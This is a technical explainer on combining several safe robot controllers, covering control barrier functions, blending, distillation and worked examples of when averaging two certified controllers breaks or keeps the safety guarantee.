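# Combining Several Safe Controllers into One: When the Safety Guarantee Survives

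## Controllers, safety guarantees and the ways to combine them

A controller is a rule that maps the measured state of a machine to a command. Cruise control, for example, reads the car's speed and computes a throttle setting many times a second. In machine learning, such a rule is usually called a policy. Engineers often have several controllers for the same machine, such as one that makes a robot walk and one that gets it up after a fall, and want a single controller that does both jobs. Some of these controllers come with a mathematical proof that the machine will stay out of danger. The combined controller is a new rule, and the proofs for the original controllers only sometimes carry over to it.

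### The feedback loop and the safe set

Sensors measure the state x of the machine, the controller turns x into a command u, motors or brakes carry the command out, the state changes, and the sensors measure again. For a cart on a rail, x is its position and velocity. Much of the theory concerns control-affine systems, whose state changes at the rate

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here f(x) is the motion under zero command (due to momentum, gravity and drag), and g(x) describes how the command affects the motion. Both functions can be arbitrarily nonlinear in x, but the command must enter the equation linearly.

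The safe set consists of the states in which nothing forbidden is happening, but a machine in it may already be unable to avoid leaving it. Suppose a cart is one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 2 m/s every second. It needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it will crash under any controller, even though it is still in the safe set. Engineers therefore look for an invariant set inside the safe set, which is a set of states that the machine, once inside, never leaves under a given controller. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as this invariance. It uses "safe set" for the invariant set and "allowable set" for the permitted states, so readers have to check which meaning of "safe set" a paper uses.

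A certificate is a mathematical object that proves that a set is invariant. With a certificate, engineers can check a condition at each state instead of computing infinitely many trajectories.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function is a certificate that works like a speed limit. It is a function h of the state, non-negative on the set to be kept and negative outside it, for which some available command always satisfies

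dh/dt ≥ −αh,

with α a positive constant. One can read h as the remaining margin. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. To leave the set, a trajectory would have to pass through h = 0 while h was falling, and the condition rules that out. (The mathematician Nagumo settled in the 1940s that behaviour on the boundary decides invariance.) Integrating the condition gives the same answer in another form: h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), so the margin can decay towards zero but cannot cross it.

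*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) gives the example of a cart whose velocity the controller sets directly. The wall is at 1 m, the cart must stay at 3 m or beyond, h = x − 3, and α is 3 per second. The barrier condition allows an approach speed of up to 21 m/s at 10 m, 3 m/s at 4 m, 0.3 m/s at 3.1 m, and zero at 3 m. The baseline controller, which aims for a point behind the wall, moves the cart at 5 m/s at 10 m, so the limit has no effect until about 3.6 m, after which the barrier condition sets the speed.

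In a control-affine system, dh/dt is linear in the command u, so at any fixed state the condition is one linear inequality that separates allowed commands from forbidden ones. The main theorem in the survey by Ames and colleagues states that a controller that always picks an allowed command keeps the set invariant if the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary and the controller is Lipschitz continuous. Lipschitz continuity means that a small change in state changes the command by at most a proportional amount.

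The proof concerns a model, and real machines deviate from their models. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) shows that if the condition also holds in a region around the set, a system pushed out by a disturbance returns to the set. Under a small, persistent disturbance, the system settles in a somewhat larger set, whose size grows with the strength of the disturbance.

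### When the command acts only on acceleration

Motors and engines produce forces, so in most machines the command u changes the acceleration and has no immediate effect on velocity. If h is a margin in position, dh/dt is a velocity and does not contain u, so the controller's choice of u cannot affect whether the barrier condition holds at that instant. Control engineers say that h has relative degree two, because one has to differentiate it twice before u appears.

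The remedy is an intermediate function,

ψ = dh/dt + a·h,

with a positive constant a. As long as ψ is non-negative, dh/dt ≥ −a·h, which is the barrier condition again, and h stays non-negative. Since ψ contains the velocity, its own rate of change contains the command, and the controller can enforce dψ/dt ≥ −bψ for a second positive constant b. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, extended the chain to any number of differentiations. What they proved invariant is the intersection of all the sets in the chain.

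The guarantee covers only starts in that intersection, where h and ψ are both non-negative. Moon and colleagues gave their cart an initial speed of 25 m/s towards the wall, with a = 4.5 and b = 0.5 per second. A start at 10 m has h = 7 and ψ = 6.5, so the guarantee covers it. A start at 5 m looks safe judging by h alone, which is 2, but ψ = −16, and in their simulation the cart hit the wall. The example puts no limit on acceleration, so weak brakes were not the cause.

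The constant a also matters when combining controllers, because two controllers can share h and still have proofs about different sets of states. Suppose a second engineer certifies another controller for the same wall and the same h, but with a = 2. The start at 10 m then has ψ = −25 + 14 = −11, which is outside that controller's certified set.

Another common certificate is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory under the controller. It proves that the system settles at the target. Any region where the function is below a fixed level is also invariant, so if such a region fits inside the safe set, every trajectory that starts in it stays safe. The Lyapunov condition is stricter than the barrier condition because it makes every smaller region of this kind invariant too.

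An invariant set can also come from forward simulation. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) start from a small certified set and add every state from which a backup controller reaches that set within a fixed time without leaving the safe set. They avoid explicit barrier functions because these get hard to find and check as the number of state variables grows. Their largest example has ten state variables.

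### Proofs, probability bounds and test records

The guarantees so far have been worst-case proofs, which cover every starting state in the set for as long as the model holds. Many controllers have weaker evidence of safety. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, distinguishes between worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees and testing. Worst-case proofs scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but they can miss rare events and depend on the distribution of inputs, which may shift after deployment.

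A probability bound typically has two layers: the probability that the controller meets its specification, and the confidence that this probability is high enough. In *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025), the controller meets its specification with at least a stated probability, and this guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ over the random draw of the data. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) offers a strict method and a statistical one for the same problem. The statistical method handles larger systems but allows a small set of states in which the certificate's conditions fail.

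A test record is a count of trial outcomes. *APEX* (2026) reports one for a humanoid robot whose four skills were combined in a single network. Over 1,000 simulated environments, the network succeeded in 98.6% of climbs onto a platform, compared with 98.8% for the specialist controller, and in 99.0% of climbs down, compared with 99.9%. Both scored 100% for lying down. If the runs were independent draws from the conditions of later use, a perfect score in 1,000 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. Without that assumption, the count gives no bound on the failure rate.

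A method's name is a poor guide to which of these a controller has. Most work called safe reinforcement learning trains controllers with penalties for violating constraints. Such a controller has a test record, but as Yun and colleagues point out, this training gives it no formal guarantee.

A probability bound does not carry over when controllers are combined, because it holds for one controller under one distribution of conditions. A blend of two controllers, each safe in 99.9% of runs, is a third controller that visits different states, so neither bound applies to it. A barrier condition allows or forbids a command at a given state regardless of which controller produced it, so one can at least test a combined command against it.

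### Four ways to combine controllers

Blending sends the machine a weighted sum of commands, u = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ. The weights are normally non-negative and add up to one, which makes the sum a convex combination. A gate computes them from the current state or observation. *CMoE* (2026), a controller for humanoid robots on varied terrain, blends the outputs of several sub-networks in this way. Control engineers also blend without learning. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) discusses a scheme in which a function with values between 0 and 1 divides the command between a nominal controller and a cautious backup.

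Engineers can also run one controller at a time. The backup controller of Yun and colleagues uses a certified linear controller inside the small certified set and a learned one outside it. Mathematically, this is a blend in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. However, the weights jump at the border, and if the command jumps with them, it no longer meets the barrier theorem's requirement of Lipschitz continuity.

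Parameter merging averages or adds the parameters of trained networks to make one network, as *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) and *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) do for robot models. In distillation, engineers train a new network to imitate the existing controllers and then run only the new one. The training loss in *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) measures only how far the new network's distribution over commands is from that of the expert assigned to each state in the training data.

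These methods are often used together. *HANDOFF* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distilled three teachers for a humanoid robot, one each for whole-body motion, walking and getting up, into a single network. That network is a mixture of experts, a model in which a gate weights or selects sub-networks, so it also blends at every step.

### Why engineers combine, and what the training optimises

One reason to combine controllers is performance. A backup controller alone is safe but slow, and mixing in a more aggressive controller recovers some speed. Averaging can also reduce noise, because errors in commands computed from different observations partly cancel. *ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024) lists this among the benefits of merging learned controllers and examines how the merged controller can stay provably safe.

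The most common reason for combining controllers in recent robotics is to get more skills into one model. Training a single standard network on many tasks causes gradient conflict, where an update that improves one task makes another worse. *MoE-Loco* (2025) measured this on five tasks for a four-legged robot, which moved on four legs in some and two in others, and found markedly less conflict in a mixture of experts than in a standard network. Yang and colleagues found that a network distilled from the whole-body teacher alone missed its commanded forward speed by 0.29 m/s on average. Adding a walking teacher reduced the error to 0.14 m/s, and the complete design reduced it to 0.06 m/s.

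None of these gains requires that a proof survive, and the training objectives reflect that. Carius, Farshidian and Hutter (2020), in *MPC-Net*, give an unusually clear case, because their objective takes constraints seriously. They wanted a fast substitute for model predictive control, which finds each command by solving an optimisation problem over the next stretch of motion. On the four-legged robot ANYmal one such update took 38 milliseconds, and their trained network needed about 0.125. The network's command is a convex combination of the commands of up to eight experts, with weights pᵢ from a gate. Training minimises

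loss = Σ over sampled states, Σ over experts, of pᵢ · H(x, uᵢ, t).

H is the control Hamiltonian, a quantity from optimal control theory that the best command minimises. It is the sum of the immediate cost of the state and the command, penalties for violated constraints (a planted foot must not slide, a swinging foot must carry no force), and the rate at which the command changes the future cost. One of the penalties is called a barrier function. This is a term from optimisation for a function that raises the cost of solutions near a constraint, and it does not certify an invariant set.

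This loss has no term for an invariant set or for any certificate an expert might have. It is a sum over sampled states, so it can be small even if the command in some rare state is badly wrong. It also scores each expert separately, although the robot executes their blend. In the walking experiments, H is a quadratic function of the command with a single minimum, so the blend scores no worse than the weighted average of the experts' scores. This bound on the score does not keep the robot out of any particular state.

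The penalties helped. The mixture violated constraints less than a single network of comparable size, and less than a mixture trained only to copy commands, which tended to fall after a few steps in a physics simulator. The gate ended up using three experts for a trot and four for a slow walk, and switched between them exactly when the feet's contact with the ground changed. These are good test results, from three-second simulated runs and trials on the real robot.

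The pattern holds six years later. Yang and colleagues' complete objective has four parts: a reward for doing the task, and terms for imitating the teachers, spreading the work over the experts, and reserving one expert for getting up. They use a control barrier function at an earlier stage, to correct squatting motions in one teacher's data that would have tipped the real robot over, but not in training the combined network.

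The alternative is to make the guarantee a requirement of the problem. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) does this for imitation of one controller, matching it as closely as possible subject to the safety constraints holding at all times. With several controllers, the problem starts from a control-affine system, a safe set S, and controllers u₁, …, uₙ, each with a certificate for an invariant set Cᵢ inside S. The controllers may share a common certificate, which they all satisfy on the same set of states, or each may have its own. The question is which of the four ways of combining them, and which mixing weights wᵢ(x), give a controller that is also certified, and on what set of states.

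## What to record about each controller, and how two safe ones can make an unsafe one

Whether a combined controller keeps a safety guarantee depends on details of the original proofs that the label "safe" leaves out. Anyone combining controllers should therefore first record, for each one, the property its designers proved, the states in which the proof holds, the certificate, and the assumptions about the machine. Without this record, someone can average the commands of two controllers that each keep a cart from hitting a wall and end up with a controller that drives the cart into it.

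### What belongs in the record

The record needs to state exactly which property each controller guarantees. For example, "the cart never reaches the wall" doesn't imply "the cart settles at its target", or the reverse. A cart can avoid the wall but stop short of its target forever, or it can reach the wall before settling at its target.

The recorded states have to include velocities and every other variable the model tracks. A list of safe positions is incomplete, because whether a proof covers a starting state can depend on its speed.

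The certificate should be there in full, with its constants, because without them an assessor cannot test a combined command against it.

The assumptions concern at least the dynamics, the measurement of the state, the sampling period and the limits on the command. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how to record them. It presents a controller that corrects a human operator's commands as little as possible. The model is linear, with a bounded disturbance added at every time step. The certificate is a robust controlled invariant set, meaning that from each state in the set, some permitted command keeps the next state in the set under any disturbance within the bound. In one experiment, a robot arm moved a 19 mm peg through passages 32 mm wide. Chaubey and colleagues limited the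 arm's speed to 0.05 m/s and its acceleration to 1 m/s², and assumed errors of at most 3 mm in position and 0.01 m/s in velocity. These error bounds, which they found by experiment, had to cover measurement noise, delay and unmodelled dynamics.

An assessor can use these figures to see what would void the guarantee. The peg has 6.5 mm of clearance on each side, and the proof assumes an error of at most 3 mm. If a worn joint or a slower camera increases the error to 4 mm, the proof no longer applies, even if the peg still gets through.

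The sampling period is easy to forget because much of the theory treats time as continuous, while real controllers compute a command and hold it until they compute the next. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, describe the common practice of proving safety in continuous time and then running the controller in steps. This works only if the steps are short, and Squires et al. cite a simulation that had to run at 200 Hz to avoid collisions.

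If a person shares control of the machine, the guarantee also depends on an assumption about how that person behaves. *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) designs a wheelchair assistant so that the user and assistant together keep the probability of a crash within a set limit. The guarantee holds if the user behaves like a statistical model learned beforehand from data on typical users, which a tired or new user may not do.

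### Two proofs about different sets

A cart starts 1 m from a wall and moves toward it at 1 m/s. Let p be the distance to the wall and v its rate of change, so p = 1 and v = −1 at the start. The command u is the cart's acceleration, positive away from the wall.

With the margin h = p, the intermediate function is ψ = v + ap. Since dψ/dt = u + av, the condition dψ/dt ≥ −bψ is a lower limit on the acceleration:

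u ≥ −(a + b)v − ab·p.

One engineer sets both rates, a and b, to 1. Another sets both to 5. Each builds a controller that asks for exactly the lowest acceleration the condition permits:

- Controller A: u = −2v − p
- Controller B: u = −10v − 25p

A's certified set allows an approach speed of up to p, where p is the distance, and B's allows up to 5p. The start is in both sets, with ψ = 0 for A and ψ = 4 for B. The distance is p = e^(−t) under A and p = (1 + 4t)e^(−5t) under B, so it never reaches zero under either controller.

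The equal blend is u = −6v − 13p. As u is the second derivative of p, the distance obeys

d²p/dt² + 6·dp/dt + 13p = 0.

Trying p = e^(st) gives s² + 6s + 13 = 0, with the roots s = −3 ± 2i. The solution is therefore e^(−3t)(C cos 2t + D sin 2t) for some constants C and D. The starting distance gives C = 1, the starting velocity gives −3C + 2D = −1 and hence D = 1, and the result is

p = e^(−3t)(cos 2t + sin 2t).

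This first reaches zero at t = 3π/8, or 1.18 s, when tan 2t = −1. The velocity is then −2√2·e^(−9π/8), so the cart hits the wall at about 0.08 m/s. This is slow, but the system is linear, so a cart that starts at 10 m and 10 m/s follows the same curve at ten times the size and hits the wall at 0.8 m/s.

The blend is unsafe because the two certificates set different lower limits on the acceleration. The average of two different numbers is below the higher one, so the blend always violates one certificate or the other. At the start, A brakes the cart at 1 m/s², while B accelerates it towards the wall at 15 m/s² because B's certificate allows 5 m/s at that distance. Their average accelerates the cart towards the wall at 7 m/s². After 0.39 s the cart is 0.44 m from the wall and moving at 1.3 m/s, three times the speed A's certified set allows there. From this state, the cart would hit the wall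 half a second later under A alone. B alone would still keep it off the wall, but from here on B's limit is the higher one, and the blend averages B's braking with A's weaker braking.

No fixed mixing weights avoid this. If B has weight w and A has 1 − w, the equation for s becomes

s² + (2 + 8w)s + (1 + 24w) = 0,

whose discriminant is −64w(1 − w). This is negative for every w strictly between 0 and 1, so the roots are complex, the distance oscillates around zero, and the cart reaches the wall. A design rule explains why A and B avoid this on their own. When Ames and colleagues describe how to construct such a certificate, they require the roots to be real and negative, in addition to a condition on the starting state. Moon and colleagues give the physical reading: with two positive rates, the limiting case of the barrier condition is an overdamped system, one that returns to zero without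 swinging through it. (With two equal rates, as here, it is just on the edge of that behaviour.) Averaging two such systems with different double roots always gives one that swings.

The two certificates are compatible. Squires and colleagues prove, for systems that run in time steps, that the smaller of two barrier functions is itself a barrier function if at every state a single command satisfies both conditions. The cart runs in continuous time, but it also has such a command, because the larger of the two accelerations satisfies both limits. The proofs no longer apply once the two controllers are averaged, but they would if both controllers satisfied one common certificate.

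The cart also shows why command limits belong in the record. Neither proof assumes any limit. From this start, A never commands more than 1 m/s², so a motor limited to 2 m/s² in both directions does not affect it. B commands up to 3.5 m/s² of braking. With the same motor, B speeds up, then cannot brake hard enough and hits the wall at about 0.3 m/s, even without blending.

### Two safe routes with an obstacle between them

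The best-known example of an unsafe average comes from shared control of robots. A person and an automated planner both send commands to the same machine, such as a wheelchair, and software combines them, usually by blending. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, pointed out that the weighted average of two safe trajectories can be unsafe.

Suppose a robot is at (−1.5, 0) and a round obstacle of radius 1 m is centred at the origin. Each second the robot receives one command, a displacement in metres. The operator's command is (1.5, 1.5), which takes the robot past the obstacle on the left. The planner's is (1.5, −1.5), which takes it past on the right. Both paths are straight lines that pass 1.5/√2 = 1.06 m from the centre, so they clear the obstacle by 6 cm. The average of the two commands is (1.5, 0). The sideways parts cancel, so the robot drives straight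 towards the obstacle's centre and hits the obstacle after a third of a second.

Unequal weights rarely help, because a blend clears the obstacle only if one of the two commands has at least 94.7% of the weight. Trautman described this dilemma in general terms. If the weights are similar, the blend is unsafe. If the planner has nearly all the weight, the machine overrides a person whose choice was safe. If the person has nearly all of it, the machine provides no assistance.

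His formal theorem concerns optimality rather than safety. He models the operator, the planner and the surrounding people or obstacles with one joint probability distribution over their future paths, and takes the most probable combination as the best command. If the operator and the planner each have one plausible path, linear blending gives exactly this command. If either has several, such as left and right around an obstacle, linear blending is in general suboptimal under his model. The paper contains no experiments. The unsafe average follows from the geometry of the obstacle and doesn't depend on the theorem or the model.

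Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, later added that it can be very hard to predict when a blend will fail in this way. He also used a thought experiment to argue against the obvious fix of ignoring unsafe commands from the human. A crowd is waiting in front of a lift, and the operator, who has heard the lift arrive, steers the robot towards the space the crowd is about to leave. The safeguard discards the command as unsafe, and the robot gets caught between the crowd and the lift. Trautman's alternative would follow the operator, but it needs the joint distribution. He acknowledges that nobody knows this distribution in advance and that designers have to approximate it.

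Later researchers in shared control mostly accept the criticism but still use blending. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes linear blending as the usual starting point and lists Trautman's framework as a probabilistic version of it, applied to wheelchairs. Chaubey and colleagues write that policy blending lacks strict safety guarantees. Their own controller gives each obstacle a set of yes-or-no variables for its sides, so the solver must choose a side. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, still count linear blending among the most widely used methods, and repeat that two safe commands can combine into one outside the safe set if that set is nonconvex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which is not true of the space around an obstacle.

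In a study by Guler and colleagues, ten people steered a robot arm in virtual reality to pick up three cubes in a cluttered scene, with five trials in each of six configurations. When the software blended the person's target with an automatic one and had no hard safety constraint, collisions tended to be more frequent than when the person steered alone. Guler and colleagues treat this as a trend because there were only ten participants. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of averaging, because assistance can cause collisions in other ways, such as by pulling the arm along a path the person did not expect. Their remedy is to apply a safety filter after the blend. Their weighting rule also gives the planner less influence as its target and the person's diverge, which is the right direction, but in the example above the planner's share would have to fall to about 5%.

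Two other systems from 2026 also use blending. *SAPS* (2026) blends a person's commands with those of a pretrained model that steers a robot from images and instructions. One of its settings weights both equally, which is the worst choice when the two steer around an obstacle on opposite sides. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a demonstrator intervenes while a learned controller is running, and the robot executes a blend of their commands, which then becomes training data. If the demonstrator steers left while the controller steers right, the controller learns from the path in between.

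*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) discusses blends of a high-performance controller with a more cautious one that has the safety proof. According to the paper, such blends are laborious to certify partly because the two controllers' commands can cancel each other, and partly because the blend can have unintended equilibria, which are states where the machine comes to rest although neither controller alone would have stopped it there. Giving the cautious controller most of the weight early avoids both problems but sacrifices the performance that was the reason for blending.

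### Why the sampling period matters here

In continuous time, the barrier condition for a control-affine system is linear in the command, so at any fixed state the average of two allowed commands is also allowed. Averaging fails for the robot at the obstacle because that example uses a one-second step.

Take h = x² + y² − 1, which is positive outside the obstacle. For a system that runs in steps, Squires and colleagues use the condition

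h(next state) ≥ (1 − λ)·h(present state),

with λ between 0 and 1. At the start h is 1.25. Either command takes the robot to a point 1.5 m from the centre, where h is again 1.25, so both satisfy the condition for any λ. The average takes the robot to the centre, where h = −1. The two commands therefore pass the same test with the same function, and their average fails it. Squires and colleagues mention the general fact behind this: in discrete time the set of safe commands can be nonconvex even when the dynamics are linear. An engineer who relies on the continuous-time result has to know how long the machine holds each command.

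Some researchers avoid the middle path by blending probabilities instead of commands. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) note in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* that a robot on a grid may have no single command between "up" and "right". They let the robot choose at random, using the mixing weights as probabilities. In the example above, such a robot would go left half the time and right half the time, and miss the obstacle every time.

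However, randomising does not preserve a probability bound over several steps. Jansen and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that makes two successive choices. Their figures imply that at each choice the riskier action leads towards the bad state with probability 0.6, and the safer action with probability 0.4. A strategy that takes one action first and the other second, in either order, reaches the bad state with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Their equal blend chooses each action with probability 0.5 at each step, so it reaches the bad state with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the limit is 0.245, both strategies meet it and the blend does not. Jansen's and Cubuktepe's groups both account for this by checking their specifications on the blended behaviour and not on its components. According to Cubuktepe and colleagues, no earlier blending method had a formal guarantee that went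 beyond statistical confidence bounds.

### Stabilising gains whose average is unstable

The blend that drove the cart into the wall was still stable, because the oscillation died out and the distance tended to zero. With one more integration between the command and the position, the blend can also be unstable.

In a triple integrator, the command sets the rate at which the acceleration changes. Consider controllers of the form

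u = −k₂·(acceleration) − k₁·(velocity) − k₀·(position),

where the constants k₀, k₁ and k₂ are the gains. Trying e^(st) for the position, as for the cart, gives the closed-loop polynomial s³ + k₂s² + k₁s + k₀. The position returns to zero from every start if all its roots have negative real parts. If a root has a positive real part, almost every motion grows without limit and sooner or later leaves any bounded safe set. Take these two:

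- Controller C: s³ + s² + s + 0.5
- Controller D: s³ + 5s² + 5s + 24

The Routh test, named after the mathematician Edward Routh, decides the matter without computing roots. A cubic of this form is stable exactly when all three gains are positive and

k₂·k₁ > k₀.

The roots move continuously as the gains change, so a stable polynomial can become unstable only when a root reaches the imaginary axis. With positive gains, no root can be zero, so a pair ±iω must reach the axis together. Substituting s = iω into the polynomial and separating real and imaginary parts gives ω² = k₁ and k₂ω² = k₀, so the boundary between stable and unstable gains is k₂k₁ = k₀.

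C passes the test because 1 × 1 = 1 exceeds 0.5, and D passes because 5 × 5 = 25 exceeds 24. Blending their commands with fixed weights averages their gains, so an equal blend has the polynomial s³ + 3s² + 3s + 12.25. The blend fails the test because 3 × 3 = 9 is less than 12.25. Two of its roots are about 0.12 ± 1.94i, so the machine completes a swing about every 3.2 seconds, and the swings double in size about every six seconds.

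For other weights, let D have weight w. Both k₂ and k₁ are then 1 + 4w, and k₀ is 0.5 + 23.5w. The blend is stable only if

(1 + 4w)² > 0.5 + 23.5w, or 16w² − 15.5w + 0.5 > 0.

This fails for every w between 0.033 and 0.935. Adding about 3% of D to C, or 7% of C to D, is enough to destabilise the machine.

The average with C can fail even when D is replaced by a polynomial farther from the border. For example, s³ + 10s² + 10s + 70 passes the test by a wide margin, with k₂k₁ = 100 against k₀ = 70, but its average with C fails, with 30.25 against 35.25. This happens because, when one controller has both k₂ and k₁ higher than the other, the product k₂k₁ at the midpoint is lower than the average of the two products, while k₀ at the midpoint is exactly the average. The test for a double integrator like the cart has no such product and requires only that both gains be positive, so fixed-weight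 blends of its stable controllers are always stable.

This failure also shows that C and D have no common Lyapunov function, although each has its own. If they shared one, it would decrease under every blend of the two controllers, and the blend would be stable.

*Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that almost any linear controller can have this problem when the system is linear, runs in time steps, and has at least two state variables and an equal number of independent commands. The only exception is the controller that brings every state to zero in a single step. For any other linear controller, and any fixed blending weight strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second linear controller that is stabilising on its own but makes the blend unstable. For example, suppose one controller turns the state (x₁,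 x₂) into (4x₂, 0) at each step, and another turns it into (0, 4x₁). Each brings every state to zero in two steps, but their average turns (x₁, x₂) into (2x₂, 2x₁), which doubles the size of the state at every step.

The theorem guarantees that every controller has a bad partner, but not that bad partners are common. Two controllers tuned for the same task with similar methods may blend without trouble. The result matters most when one of the two is a neural network whose inner workings nobody has analysed, because then nothing rules out that the two are a bad pair. This is the case that interested Li and colleagues. They note that earlier work avoided the problem by assuming that the two controllers' commands never differ by more than a fixed amount. They reply that this is hard to verify far from the target, and that there is little reason to combine two controllers that are already alike.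 Control theory does have a way to describe stabilising controllers so that their averages stay stable, but it doesn't work by averaging gains.

### The record as a form

The entries fit on one page, and the last two columns show them for the cart controllers A and B. Both engineers could truthfully have written just "never reaches the wall", but the mismatch appears only in the entries for the states and the certificate.

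| Entry | What to write down | Cart controller A | Cart controller B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property proved | Invariance, convergence to a target, or a probability bound with its confidence level | Never reaches the wall | Never reaches the wall |
| States covered | The full set, including velocities | p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −p | p ≥ 0 and v ≥ −5p |
| Certificate | The function or computed set, with all constants | h = p, ψ = v + p, both rates 1 | h = p, ψ = v + 5p, both rates 5 |
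| Dynamics | The model, the largest disturbance, and any assumed human behaviour | dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, no disturbance | dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u, no disturbance |
| State measurement | Which quantities, with what error and delay | p and v, exact | p and v, exact |
| Sampling period | How long the machine holds each command | Continuous time | Continuous time |
| Command limits | Limits in the proof, and the largest command the controller asks for | No limit assumed; asks for up to 1 m/s² from the example start | No limit assumed; asks for up to 15 m/s² from the example start |

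## Blending commands under one shared safety condition

Blending preserves the safety guarantee when all the controllers satisfy the same barrier condition, the system is control-affine, and the permitted commands form a convex set. Every convex combination of the controllers' commands then satisfies the barrier condition too. A few lines of algebra prove this and show what the controllers' conditions must have in common to count as the same. This requirement is easy to miss, and at least one published theorem omits it.

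### The theorem and its proof

Take a control-affine system, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, whose commands must stay in a convex set U, such as a fixed range for each motor. Let C be the set of states where h ≥ 0. Suppose that at every state in C, each of n controllers gives a command u_k that lies in U and satisfies the barrier condition

∇h·f + ∇h·g·u_k + αh ≥ 0.

Here ∇h is the gradient of h, and the first two terms add up to dh/dt under controller k. Let the mixing weights w_k be non-negative and sum to one. We claim that the blend u = Σ w_k u_k also lies in U and satisfies the condition everywhere in C.

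Multiply each inequality by its weight:

w_k ∇h·f + w_k ∇h·g·u_k + w_k αh ≥ 0.

This step needs non-negative weights, because a negative one would reverse the inequality. Now add the n inequalities:

(Σ w_k) ∇h·f + ∇h·g·(Σ w_k u_k) + (Σ w_k) αh ≥ 0.

The middle term is where most of the assumptions enter. The commands can move inside a single bracket only because the system is linear in the command and because the factor ∇h·g is identical for all controllers. It is identical if they share h, share the model, and compute their commands from the same current state. Since the weights add up to one, the two outer sums disappear, leaving

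∇h·f + ∇h·g·u + αh ≥ 0,

which is the barrier condition for the blend. With weights that added up to 0.9, the inequality would count only 90% of the machine's own motion and would prove nothing about the real one. Finally, u lies in U because U is convex.

The barrier theorem guarantees invariance if the blend satisfies the shared condition and the theorem's other requirements, including Lipschitz continuity. Fixed weights preserve this continuity, but weights that change during operation may not.

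The controllers can use different values of the constant α. If controller k satisfies the condition with its own α_k, the same algebra shows that the blend satisfies it with Σ w_k α_k. The guarantee also holds under a bounded disturbance if every controller allows for the worst case, because the worst case subtracts the same term from every inequality. With several obstacles, the proof applies to each barrier function separately, but every controller has to satisfy the condition for all of them. The argument also works for a common Lyapunov function, with the inequality reversed.

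For systems that run in steps, a similar argument works if the safe set itself is convex and the next state depends linearly on the command. The blend's next state is then the weighted average of the next states that the individual commands would have produced, and a convex set contains every weighted average of its points. The space around an obstacle is not convex, so averaging two safe routes around it could cause a collision.

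Song, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, used the linearity of the barrier condition to reuse drone controllers. One controller flew a simulated drone from (5, 5) to (35, 28) and another flew it to (35, 14), both with barrier conditions for the obstacles. A weighted mixture of the two brought the drone within a tolerance of a new target at (35, 21) without a collision. They also ran the mixed command through a safety filter, which would have nothing to correct if the theorem applied in full. They report that the mixture does not react to the new states the drone visits, so it fails the requirement that all commands come from the same current state.

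### What happens when an assumption fails

A ship moves at a constant 1 m/s, and its controller sets the heading θ, measured from the direction straight towards a quay. The distance p to the quay changes at the rate −cos θ, which is not linear in θ. One controller sets θ to 90° and another sets it to −90°, so each keeps the ship parallel to the quay and satisfies the barrier condition at any distance. The average of the two headings is θ = 0, which steers the ship straight towards the quay.

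An engineer could rewrite the model with the velocity vector as the command. The system is then control-affine, but a constant speed restricts the commands to a circle, which is not convex. The two velocities average to zero, and a ship that cannot slow down cannot carry out that command. If the ship can slow down and stop, the permitted commands fill the disc, so the theorem applies and the blended command stops the ship.

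A safe blend can still leave the robot stuck. Suppose two continuous-time controllers satisfy the same barrier condition for a round obstacle, and one passes it on the left while the other, its mirror image, passes it on the right. On the line through the obstacle's centre, their sideways commands cancel in an equal blend. The barrier condition limits the forward speed, and this limit falls to zero at the obstacle, so the robot slows down in front of it and never gets past.

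### Repairing the cart

The two cart controllers whose blend hit the wall shared the margin h = p, where p is the distance to the wall. But their first rates differed, so their intermediate functions were v + p and v + 5p. The controllers have to share the same intermediate function because the command acts on it.

Give both controllers the first rate 1 and leave the second rates at 1 and 5. Controller A is still u = −2v − p, and B becomes u = −6v − 5p. Their equal blend is

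u = −4v − 3p.

With ψ = v + p, the rate dψ/dt is u + v. This equals −ψ under A, −5ψ under the new B, and −3ψ under the blend. If ψ starts non-negative, it stays non-negative in all three cases. Since dp/dt = −p + ψ, the distance p is always at least p(0)·e^(−t), so the cart never reaches the wall. Under this blend, a cart that starts from rest at 1 m follows p = 1.5e^(−t) − 0.5e^(−3t). If B has weight w instead of one half, ψ decays at the rate 1 + 4w, and the cart still never reaches the wall.

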